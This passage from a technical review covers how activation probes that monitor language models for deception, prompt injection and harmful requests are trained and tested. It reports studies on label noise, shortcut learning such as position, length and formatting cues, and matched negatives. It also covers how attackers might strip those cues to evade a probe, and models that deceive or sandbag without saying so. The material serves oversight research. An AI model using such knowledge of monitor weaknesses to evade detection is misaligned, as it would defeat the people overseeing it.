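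Natarajan and colleagues argue from these results that an organisation should decide which kinds of deception worry it and build probes for those. Part of their case is that the baseline probe raised false alarms on harmless fiction and on a truthful answer about aircraft safety from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The probe for overt lies did not flag that answer. They say the baseline may respond when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

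The case against a universal probe is incomplete, though, because every candidate came from a single instruction pair, and the study doesn't show how a probe trained on several types together would do. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 or higher, which suggests that these types largely share a direction. Von Klinski and colleagues also built a single probe from true and false answers, some given under orders to answer falsely, and its AUROC on the character test was at least 0.90 in all three of their models. But that probe detects false statements, not concealment or sandbagging.

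Better instructions also worked less well than real examples. Natarajan and colleagues fitted probes directly to part of each test dataset, and these probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

### Whose text it is

A lie detector for a deployed model has to score that model's own replies (on-policy text). Its training texts often come from people or other models (off-policy text) because such collections already exist. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The off-policy replies came from DolusChat, the collection behind the paired-replies probe in the table. For on-policy text, the researchers prompted the monitored model to answer each question once truthfully and once deceptively, then kept the pairs that a grading model confirmed. This worked for about 90% of the prompts.

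They set each threshold to catch a fixed share of the lies and counted how many truthful replies the probe flagged. With off-policy text in both training and testing, the false-positive rate at 90% recall was below 3% for every model with more than a billion parameters. When they trained a probe on off-policy text and tested it on replies that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had written itself, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high recall. For the 70-billion-parameter model, training on the model's own replies and testing on off-policy text raised the false-positive rate almost as much. The rate stayed low when they both trained and tested on that model's own replies.

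Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the mismatch between the two kinds of text, and note that the off-policy replies were shorter and followed instructions better. A probe for emails or web pages has no on-policy text to train on, so the equivalent precaution is to collect training texts from the same kinds of writers whose text the probe will be used on.

On-policy lies can still differ in what prompted them. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, collected replies in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct deceived because it was instructed to, and others in which the scenario offered only an incentive. Probes trained on the spontaneous cases had an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones. Probes trained on the instructed cases reached at most 0.918 on the spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous cases.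 When probes trained on instructed replies also had to classify the type of deception, they identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces that carry over better, and that its noisier labels may have discouraged the probe from relying on features of one setting. The study covers only one model. Kirch and colleagues (2026), whose work Checkervarty cites, found that the method of producing training replies matters most for behaviours that depend on intent rather than on the visible form of the text.

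### How many synthetic texts, and of how many kinds

Checkervarty measured how many synthetic conversations a probe needs for training. Four language models wrote examples covering three targets, which were high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Probes on Gemma-3-27B were trained on 10 to 590 of these examples and tested on 14 datasets from other sources. Probes reached half of their eventual gain after a median of 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harm, but 164 for instruction-following.

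Most of this gap came from differences in how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on other kinds. Within a single kind of conversation, 7 to 11 examples were enough for half the gain, whatever the target. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds. For instruction-following, where failures range from needless refusals to contradicting a document the user supplied, the AUROC was 0.80. Examples of one failure did not replace examples of another well, so the training set needed enough of each.

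Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning. The developer lists the K kinds of conversation that the pattern covers, generates some of each, and measures T, the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the rest. The number of examples needed for one kind is then multiplied by

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The rule gives a multiplier of 1.12 for four kinds with T = 0.98, and 3 for six kinds with T = 0.80. The rule is rough, since the measured multiplier for instruction-following was about 5.

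Adding more synthetic text doesn't always improve a probe. Probes trained on real examples of a given kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on that kind, while those trained on synthetic examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. A better description of the expected conversations helped more than additional text, raising the AUROC for instruction-following by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators, but for harm by at most 0.03.

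### Who assigns the labels

The easiest labels to produce are based on how each example was generated. A reply is labelled deceptive if the model was prompted to deceive, and a synthetic text is labelled harmful if the generator was asked for harmful text. These labels are wrong whenever the model ignores the prompt. Stored answer keys can also be wrong. The probes in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) were trained on labels that marked some correct answers as incorrect.

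If a model wasn't instructed to show the behaviour, a person or a grading model has to label its text. Luikham used GPT-4.1 Mini to label the spontaneous replies. In a check of 120 replies, its labels matched a human rater's on 85% for fabrication and 82% for omission. One recurring error was to report an omission only because a reply left out details the user hadn't needed.

Developers can discard examples whose labels are doubtful. For the real conversations about instruction-following, Checkervarty kept a pair only if two grading models both confirmed its labels, and then checked a share of the examples by hand. The labels for high-stakes conversations came from GPT-4o's ratings. Conversations rated 8 or more counted as positive, those rated 3 or less counted as negative, and the rest were discarded. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the language model classified correctly when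 asked directly. Filters like these make labels more reliable, but they also remove borderline texts, so a training set filtered this way will lack the clean texts that a probe is most likely to flag.

### How wrong labels move the boundary

Suppose the two classes are equally large and a random share ρ of the labels in each is wrong. The average of the examples labelled positive is then (1 − ρ)μ₊ + ρμ₋, and the average of those labelled negative is (1 − ρ)μ₋ + ρμ₊. Their difference is

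(1 − 2ρ)(μ₊ − μ₋)

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, the difference between the class averages shrinks by a fifth, but on average its direction and the midpoint stay the same. Random variation between texts then has more influence on the difference-of-means probe's estimated direction, w. More examples can make up for that.

Random labelling errors in only one class move the threshold. If a grader labels 20% of the clean texts as positive, the average score of the texts labelled positive shifts towards the clean average. A threshold set midway between the two averages then moves from 50% to 42% of the way from the clean average to the true positive average. For normally distributed scores with averages two standard deviations apart, this raises the false-positive rate from 16% to 20% and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

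Systematic labelling errors also rotate the probe's decision boundary. In the earlier example with two coordinates, suppose a grader labels the two more formal human-written texts, (2, 2) and (1, 2), as machine-written. The difference of means changes from (3, 1) to about (2.67, 2), so the weight on formality grows from a third of the other weight to three-quarters of it. The probe now flags the human-written text at (2, 2), which it previously classified correctly. If the same grader labelled the test set, this false positive would count as a correct detection.

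Systematic label errors also reduced accuracy more than random ones in an experiment from *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which used logistic regression to sort texts into 12 topics by their words, not by activations. With 20% of the training labels wrong, accuracy fell by 6.9 points when the errors were random and by 10.1 points when the wrong labels named a topic that was easy to confuse with the right one. With 40% wrong, the losses were 19.5 and 35.1 points. For linear probes on activations, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reports that random errors in 5–15% of labels only slightly weakened the correlation between the probes' outputs and features from another method of reading activations.

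Wrong labels can also lead to a poor choice of fitting method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) flipped up to half of the training labels in 113 datasets. They fixed the fitting methods in advance because they could not reliably identify the best one using validation data with the same errors.

### Few positive examples and many negative ones

Clean text is usually plentiful, so a developer with few positive examples must decide how many negatives to add. In ordinary logistic regression, unequal classes add log(n₊/n₋) to the score, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, this term is −5.9, so a threshold of zero would miss most texts with the pattern. The equal class weighting described earlier, which gives each positive example a weight of n₋/n₊, cancels the term. *Reasoning Models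 Know When They're Right* (2025) multiplies this weight by an adjustable factor α, which in the ideal case adds log α to every score.

The extra negatives help because they make the clean average more precise. If a coordinate has variance σ² within each class, the sampling variance of the difference of means is σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋. This is 0.4σ² with five examples of each class, and about 0.2σ² with 5 positives and 1,750 negatives. Almost all of the remaining variance comes from the five positives, and adding more clean texts can't reduce that part.

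In the spam experiment by Tyagi and Heimersheim, adding more ordinary emails raised AUROC by 0.045 and recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.093. They repeated the comparison for honesty, using replies by Llama-3.3-70B to prompts that pressured it to contradict its answer to a neutral question. With 1 to 10 dishonest replies, adding honest replies up to a total of 340 raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 and recall by 0.034 for the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150 dishonest replies, the AUROC gain shrank to 0.007.

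The benefit did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages. With 1 to 10 spam emails in training, the extra clean emails raised AUROC on SMS spam by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50 to 150 spam emails, they lowered AUROC by 0.011 and recall by 0.059. One possible reason is that 1,750 clean emails show what is normal in email, which is a poor guide to what is normal in text messages.

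They also added positive examples by having GPT-4o mini write new spam from the 1 to 10 real emails. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. With ten or twenty times as many positives, performance got worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to fit the generator's style. Performance fell sharply for probes that compare a text with the average of each class, possibly because many similar synthetic emails pull the positive average towards that style.

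## What the probe may learn instead of the pattern

A probe may learn a shortcut, which is a feature that separates the training labels but isn't the target pattern. For example, a spam probe may learn the style of the model that wrote its training emails. Other common shortcuts are a text's length, its position in a conversation, its formatting and particular trigger words. A probe that relies on a shortcut raises false alarms on clean text with the same feature. Developers can easily miss this problem, because a shortcut raises the test score whenever the test data come from the same process as the training data.

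### How a shortcut passes a held-out test

Suppose a probe must detect injected instructions, and ten standardised coordinates of the activation differ between the two classes. One reflects the injection, and the other nine reflect how far the conversation has gone. In the collected data, injections always appear late in a conversation and clean examples always come from early in one, so all ten coordinates equal 1 in every positive example and −1 in every clean one.

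The difference of means gives the ten coordinates equal weights. So does logistic regression, because the coordinates are interchangeable and its penalty on squared weights is smallest when they share the weight equally. With weights of 0.1 and an offset of zero, positive examples score 1 and clean ones score −1. The probe's AUROC is 1.0 on a random fifth of the data held out for testing, because lateness matches the label there too. More data of the same kind would not change this. But a clean text late in a conversation scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is a false alarm, and an injection early in a conversation scores −0.8, which is a miss.

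The remedy is to add clean texts that have the shortcut, in this case late clean texts, to the training set. Only the first coordinate then separates them from the attacks, and logistic regression with a weak penalty puts almost all its weight there. A difference-of-means probe can still flag late clean texts. If half of the clean texts are late, each position coordinate averages 0 over the clean texts, so the direction becomes (2, 1, …, 1). Late clean texts then score 7, above the midpoint threshold of 4.5.

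### Detecting an injection without reading the model

Something similar happened with real injection probes. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on agents working in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. They labelled each moment by whether the agent had just read injected text. Their hardest test used only applications, attack wordings and system prompts absent from training. On this test, the best layer's AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 in eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

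Dong and colleagues found that the gap between training and test AUROC narrowed as they added training data, and they took this as a sign that their probes relied less on shortcuts. One probe also reached an AUROC of 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks. But a gap can reveal only shortcuts that stop working in the test data, so a probe can rely on a shortcut even when the gap is zero, as in the ten-coordinate example.

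Kale and Vishwanath re-examined this kind of probe in six open models from four families, using about 23,000 agent runs per model. The standard evaluation takes its negative examples from other moments in attacked runs, so these examples can differ from the positive ones in timing and in how much text the agent has just read.

To see how much these differences revealed, Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers computed without activations. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

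This baseline had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on new tasks in the four applications used for training. Trained on two applications and tested on the other two, it still reached 0.91–0.96. The standard probes scored 0.97–1.00. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80–0.86, and the lengths accounted for the rest, because an injection usually makes a tool output longer.

Clean twins remove most of these clues. In 85–89% of the pairs checked in four of the models, adding the injection to the clean prompt reproduced the attacked prompt token for token. The baseline's AUROC fell to 0.65–0.75 against twins and to 0.59–0.65 against look-alikes, which also add a similar amount of text.

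The standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.87 against twins in familiar applications, higher than this baseline's, so they had learned something about the injection itself. But at the default threshold, they flagged 80% of twins, along with a median 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

### Adding matched negatives

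Kale and Vishwanath then changed the training data. For each attack in one formatted style, they added its clean twin and a look-alike. They also included every other moment of the clean runs, so that position no longer predicted the label. They added the attacker's request in plain text as extra positives, so that formatting alone would not predict the label either. Each model had roughly 5,000 positive moments, but only 445–584 formatted attacks with a twin and a look-alike.

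In familiar applications, the new probe flagged a median 17% of twins, 11% of look-alikes and 33% of harmless instructions, and still caught 96% of plain-text attacks. It also used a more strongly regularised logistic regression, but that accounts for only part of the improvement. With the original data, the same classifier flagged 59% of twins and 95% of look-alikes. The median AUROC against twins rose from 0.87 for the standard probe to 0.92 with the new classifier alone and 0.98 with both the new classifier and the new data. All three scored close to 1.00 in the standard evaluation.

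The next table shows what each addition fixed. It gives the median percentage of texts flagged at the default threshold across the six models. Every row uses the same classifier and layer, so the first row differs slightly from the figures above.

| Training data | Twins, familiar applications | Look-alikes, familiar | Twins, new applications | Look-alikes, new | Plain-text attacks, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
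| Standard | 57 | 96 | 39 | 82 | 87 |
| + clean moments from other positions | 45 | 94 | 33 | 79 | 83 |
| + twins | 22 | 89 | 24 | 61 | 76 |
| + look-alikes | 37 | 12 | 16 | 14 | 60 |
| + plain-text attacks | 64 | 96 | 38 | 82 | 89 |
| + twins and look-alikes | 16 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 56 |
| + all additions | 17 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 58 |

In familiar applications, twins removed most of the false alarms caused by position but hardly affected those caused by formatting. Look-alikes did the reverse, although they also had some effect on twins. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less than adding twins, so the benefit came from matching the moment and not just from more clean text.

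The formatting fix carried over only partly to other formats. The look-alikes in the training data all used one style of block. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices behind a "TODO:" or a mock system message, the new probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on the standard data. A developer therefore needs look-alikes for each format used in the positive examples.

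Detection was weaker in new applications. At the default threshold, the new probe caught only 58% of plain-text attacks there, compared with 95% for the standard probe. The look-alikes appear to have caused most of this loss, since adding them alone reduced detection from 87% to 60% in the table. Part of the loss occurred because scores were lower overall in new applications. The new probe ranked plain-text attacks above their twins with a median AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the standard probe, so a lower threshold could catch some of the missed attacks.

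The results are more mixed when the probes are compared at equal false-positive rates. With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean twins, matched negatives raised the share of formatted attacks caught in new applications from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% for Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b, the probes with and without matched negatives both caught 91%. The share fell slightly for two Nemotron models, to 54% and 58%, and the two probes caught only 23% and 31% for Qwen3.5-9B. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference. For four of the six models, however, the agent had ignored most of the attacks that the probe with matched negatives missed.

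All of these results come from AgentDojo, which reuses the same attacker account throughout an application. Some of the detection in familiar applications may therefore depend on a bank account number or email address that appeared in the probe's training data.

### Harmless versions of malicious prompts

Probes for harmful requests can learn similar shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines, another common type of classifier, on last-token activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The positive examples came from collections of malicious prompts, and the negatives from collections of ordinary instructions and questions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

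GPT-4o then made the malicious prompts harmless, preserving their grammar and length, by replacing dangerous words with harmless ones that sounded or looked similar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across 24 combinations of model and training data, the probes classified 8–37% of these prompts correctly. Since every rewritten prompt should have been labelled benign, their false-positive rate was 63–92%.

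To test whether phrasing was responsible, they had GPT-4o rewrite the harmless prompts again, this time keeping the meaning but changing the sentence patterns. Accuracy recovered to 83–100% on the two collections they tested. Trigger words also mattered, as the probes flagged 40–80% of the safe but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest.

Simple word counts were almost enough to pass the original test. Without access to the language model's activations, Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each word or short word sequence as separate evidence, had accuracies of 84–100% on the same splits, mostly above 95%.

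Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their main evidence is that three kinds of classifier, including a small neural network, all fell to about 23–30% accuracy on the rewritten prompts. But all three were trained on the same kind of data, in which malicious and ordinary prompts differed in phrasing as well as in harmfulness, with no matched negatives to separate the two. In Kale and Vishwanath's experiment, changing only the training data greatly reduced the classifier's false alarms, which suggests that the training set is a large part of the problem.

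Some of the rewritten prompts may also have been odd in ways that natural harmless requests are not, since the instructions to GPT-4o gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Harmless counterparts written by a person would show more clearly how often such a probe flags the harmless requests users actually make.

### Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier

A text-only baseline learns from the same labelled texts as the probe but uses features of the wording instead of activations. Naive Bayes is one example. A more common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many texts. On XSTest, Tsatsos also tried short character sequences and prompt length. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent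 that it beats the strongest text-only baseline.

Many probes beat a TF-IDF classifier, which sees only word statistics, by less than their raw scores suggest. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe classified emotions with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. TF-IDF reached 54.6%, and a probe on the token vectors from before the first layer came within 0.1 points of that. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), sycophancy probes beat TF-IDF by 0.01–0.03 AUROC for a Gemma model and 0.03–0.08 for a Llama model. But word statistics don't explain every probe's performance. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that a word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than an attention probe on its evaluation sets.

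For a fair comparison, the probe and the baseline need the same training examples, because a baseline trained on too few labels would make the probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the AUROC of a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000.

A probe and the text classifier it is compared with need access to the same text. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that before the model had reasoned about whether to intervene, probes barely beat a text classifier given only the prompt, but afterwards they clearly beat it. By then the activations could reflect the model's written reasoning, which the classifier had not seen. Some of the probes' later advantage could therefore come from a decision the model had already stated in that reasoning.

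*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this directly by filtering out text that gave away the target behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

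If a text-only classifier matches the probe, the test gives no evidence that reading activations helps. The match doesn't prove that the two use the same features. For a stylistic target such as a recurrent phrase, it may only mean that the pattern is visible in the words. A probe that beats the text-only classifier may still depend on a shortcut that is missing from the classifier's input. Kale and Vishwanath's text filter, for example, read only the latest tool output, so it had no information about position in the conversation.

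That filter learned the formatting shortcut as readily as the probes did. When trained on the standard data, it flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications, and matched negatives reduced this to 4%. It then separated formatted attacks from their twins about as well as the probe (AUROC 0.99 versus 0.98). The probe did better when the familiar wording was missing. In new applications, it flagged 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, while the text filter flagged none.

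### Metadata and output confidence

Metadata baselines, such as the seven conversation statistics, use facts about a text but ignore its content. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had earlier compared probes with such a baseline on a web agent that reads screenshots and text. When the injection was in the text of a page or a tool output, the probes had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A baseline using four numbers, including the prompt's length and how much longer it was than its clean version, had an AUROC of 1.000 in both cases.

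The perfect score was guaranteed because the extra length is zero for every clean example and positive for every attack. A deployed monitor could not measure extra length, since it has no clean version to compare with. The result shows that a high score on this test set is poor evidence that a probe detects malicious content. It doesn't show that the probes used length, and their much lower scores suggest that they made little use of it.

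A weak metadata baseline can also give false reassurance. When the attack was a banner drawn on the screenshot, metadata reached an AUROC of only 0.614, while the probe reached 0.998. But when Li and colleagues replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, colour and position, the probe still separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC for separating malicious banners from gibberish ones was 0.489, about chance.

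The probe detected more than a coloured box, since it ranked malicious banners above plain rectangles with an AUROC of 0.990 and above harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.718. With only 20 test runs, the 95% interval for the gibberish comparison was 0.327–0.647, so a moderate difference remains possible. The gibberish also kept the attacks' punctuation and mix of capitals, which may be part of what the probe had learned.

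When a probe targets the model's own answers, another useful baseline is output confidence, the probability the model gives to the words it writes. A probe for wrong answers may partly detect uncertainty, which output confidence already measures. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 500 trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Output confidence had the higher AUROC, by 0.023 to 0.101, in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The probe's AUROC was slightly higher in the two smaller models.

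A probe that performs worse than output confidence can still be useful, because it can read the prompt's activations and raise an alarm before the model starts to answer, when output confidence isn't yet available. Comparing the two also doesn't show whether the probe relies on uncertainty. To test that, a developer could check whether the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones when the model is equally confident in both. Output confidence is a less natural baseline for a probe that looks for injections in a web page, because the label doesn't depend on the model's answer.

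### Control tasks with random labels

A flexible probe may also memorise its task, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

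Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The linear probe's accuracy on the real task therefore depended less on memorising words, although it could also memorise a good deal.

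Later work questioned this interpretation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task is a poor counterpart to a real language task because its best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends both on the probe and on how easily a word can be identified from the activations.

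A simpler version shuffles the labels across all training examples. Li and colleagues did this with their banner probe. The retrained probe classified the shuffled training data perfectly, as is common with more coordinates than examples, but had an AUROC of 0.492 on test data with the real labels. This rules out some errors, such as a leak between training and test data that doesn't depend on the labels. It can't detect the banner shortcut, because shuffling breaks the label's link to the shortcut as well as its link to the pattern.

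To test for a known shortcut, the shuffle must preserve the link between that shortcut and the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether activations from different positions in a model's reasoning will lead to success. Some positions succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well by identifying the position. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes the individual outcomes. All 50 probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. Position therefore can't explain their whole score, but another shortcut still could.

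### When a shortcut also holds in use

A monitor doesn't have to work for the right reasons. If nearly every injection in real traffic came in a conspicuous block, and clean text almost never did, a probe that detected the block would be useful. Whether it is acceptable then depends on how common the shortcut is in the clean text it will read. Let q be the share of clean texts with the shortcut, and let f₁ and f₀ be the false-positive rates with and without it. The overall rate is

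q f₁ + (1 − q) f₀

If a probe flags 98% of look-alikes, those look-alikes add about 0.1 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate when they make up 0.1% of clean traffic, and 9.8 points when they make up 10%. In familiar applications, a stricter threshold set on normal traffic reduced the share of look-alikes flagged by Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe from 98% to 22%, but the probe with matched negatives flagged only 2%.

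The argument is weaker when the shortcut comes from how a benchmark was built. Kale and Vishwanath attribute the position and length clues to AgentDojo, where injections appear at predictable points and usually add text. Real traffic need not follow either pattern. A developer can check by comparing how often the shortcut appears in attacks and in clean text from the intended application, if examples of both exist.

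An attacker can also remove the shortcut on purpose, for example by placing an injection early in a conversation or leaving out the usual formatting. Dong and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.999, without retraining the probes, on attacks that a language model had repeatedly rewritten. But the search kept rewrites that fooled the agent, without selecting for those that also lowered the probe's score. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the probe would detect attacks by someone who knows which shortcut it relies on.

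## Testing on forms of the pattern that were held out

A probe that has learned a shortcut will still do well on test examples that come from the same process as its training data. A harder test holds out a whole form of the target pattern, such as every text on one topic or from one source. The developer uses those texts only to measure the finished probe, not to train or tune it.

### Five tests, from easier to harder

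The table's example is a probe for injected instructions, trained on English-language attacks meant to make a banking agent move money.

| Held-out texts | Example | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of a known kind | Other attacks of the same design | The probe did more than memorise its training texts | There were too few examples, or the fit went wrong |
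| New topic | Attacks on a travel agent | The score doesn't depend on banking vocabulary | The probe relied partly on the topic |
| New sub-type | Instructions to leak a password | The probe detects something that both sub-types share | The training set was too narrow, or the model represents the sub-types differently |
| New genre or source | Attacks in computer code, collected by other people | The score survives a change of format, length and collection method | The probe relied on features of its sources |
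| New language | Attacks in Spanish | The score doesn't depend on English wording | The probe relied on English wording, or the model handles Spanish differently |

Passing this test rules out only shortcuts that rely on features missing from the new texts. A probe that detects conspicuous blocks will still pass if the travel attacks also use them.

The order is only a rough guide, because a new language can be an easier test than a new sub-type. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In *Rift* (2026), deception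 probes still worked in a new language after the researchers matched the lengths of the prompts.

### Leave-one-group-out testing

The result of a single held-out test depends on which form the developer happened to hold out. Leave-one-group-out testing repeats the test, holding out each group once. A group can be a topic, a sub-type, a dataset or a language. With K groups, the procedure for each group i is as follows.

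1. Set aside all texts in group i, along with their near copies, clean twins and translations.
2. For each candidate setting (layer, tokens, pooling rule and strength of regularisation), run a smaller leave-one-group-out test on the other K − 1 groups. Choose the setting with the best average.
3. Choose the threshold from the scores that clean texts received in step 2 while their own group was held out.
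4. Fit the probe to all K − 1 groups with the chosen setting. Calculate the means and standard deviations for standardising from these groups only.
5. Score group i once, and record its AUROC, recall and false-positive rate.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to get wrong. Picking the layer that works best on group i would inflate the result, as with any test set. Adjusting the threshold on group i would hide a shift in the scores that would cause false alarms in use. With 17 groups and 12 candidate settings, the tuning takes 17 × 16 × 12 = 3,264 fits, which is feasible for logistic regression. The developer then fits the final probe to all K groups, so the results describe the procedure and not that exact probe.

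*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the method to eight types of scenario written in both Chinese and English. The researchers ran it separately for each language because otherwise a translation of a held-out scenario could have appeared in the training set.

A probe can still learn a shortcut when a group is held out of training. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) studies probes that grade the language level of essays by learners. Exam questions often set the topic, so within one collection a probe can infer the level from the topic. When the researchers held out a whole collection, the probes could still learn this shortcut from the others, but it no longer helped them on the held-out essays.

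Two probes also need the same kind of test before they can be compared. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. Probes trained on standard data reached nearly 100% accuracy from the format alone, so the researchers tested them on new datasets with a different format. They trained a second set of probes on data in which format no longer predicted the label, and tested it on a random fifth of that data. High accuracy on that fifth would show that the second set had learned more than format, but not that it would work on data from a new source.

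### Malicious prompts from new sources

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much ordinary cross-validation overstates a probe's performance on new sources. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, injections, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and ordinary text. Fomin merged two datasets that used identical system prompts, leaving 17 groups.

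| Model | AUROC, random splits | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so with random splits a probe can get the label right by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the Llama model's activations with 89% accuracy. These single-class datasets explain only part of the drop in accuracy on held-out data, because accuracy on five datasets that contain both classes was also 12.5 points lower when the dataset was held out than with random splits.

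False alarms rose sharply on some unseen sources. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of test emails from Enron, a dataset of benign office emails, when its training set included other Enron emails, and 17.4% of Enron emails when it included none. At the same threshold, its false-positive rate on the other four benign datasets ranged from 0.4% to 7.6% when each was held out. Recall varied even more. The probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench.

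The AUROCs for held-out datasets combine scores from 17 probes, because AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class. Combining scores can lower the AUROC even if every probe ranks its own texts perfectly. For example, one probe might score a malicious prompt 3 and a benign one 1, while another scores its malicious prompt 0 and its benign one −2. Each probe has an AUROC of 1, but the combined AUROC is 0.75, because the second malicious prompt scores below the first benign one. The lower figure is appropriate if the monitor will use one threshold for all sources.

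Some of Fomin's choices may inflate the results. To compare models, Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, which breaks the rule in step 2. The effect was probably small for the Llama model, whose best layer averaged 82.3% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the last layer. Fomin also warns that if several datasets were constructed in the same way, holding out one leaves similar texts in the training set. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can then overstate generalisation too, though by less than random splits do.

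Using more datasets did not solve the problem. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 29 datasets and five kinds of probe. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.998 with random splits, but on held-out datasets the five kinds of probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92. The results varied widely, depending mainly on which dataset was held out.

### High-stakes situations in real conversations

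Bajwa and Poesio trained their probes for high-stakes situations on single user messages written by GPT-4o, then tested them on real conversations with several turns. AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28 for all five probes. The mean-pooled logistic regression dropped from 0.993 on new synthetic messages to 0.774 on the real conversations, and the attention probe dropped from 0.996 to 0.755.

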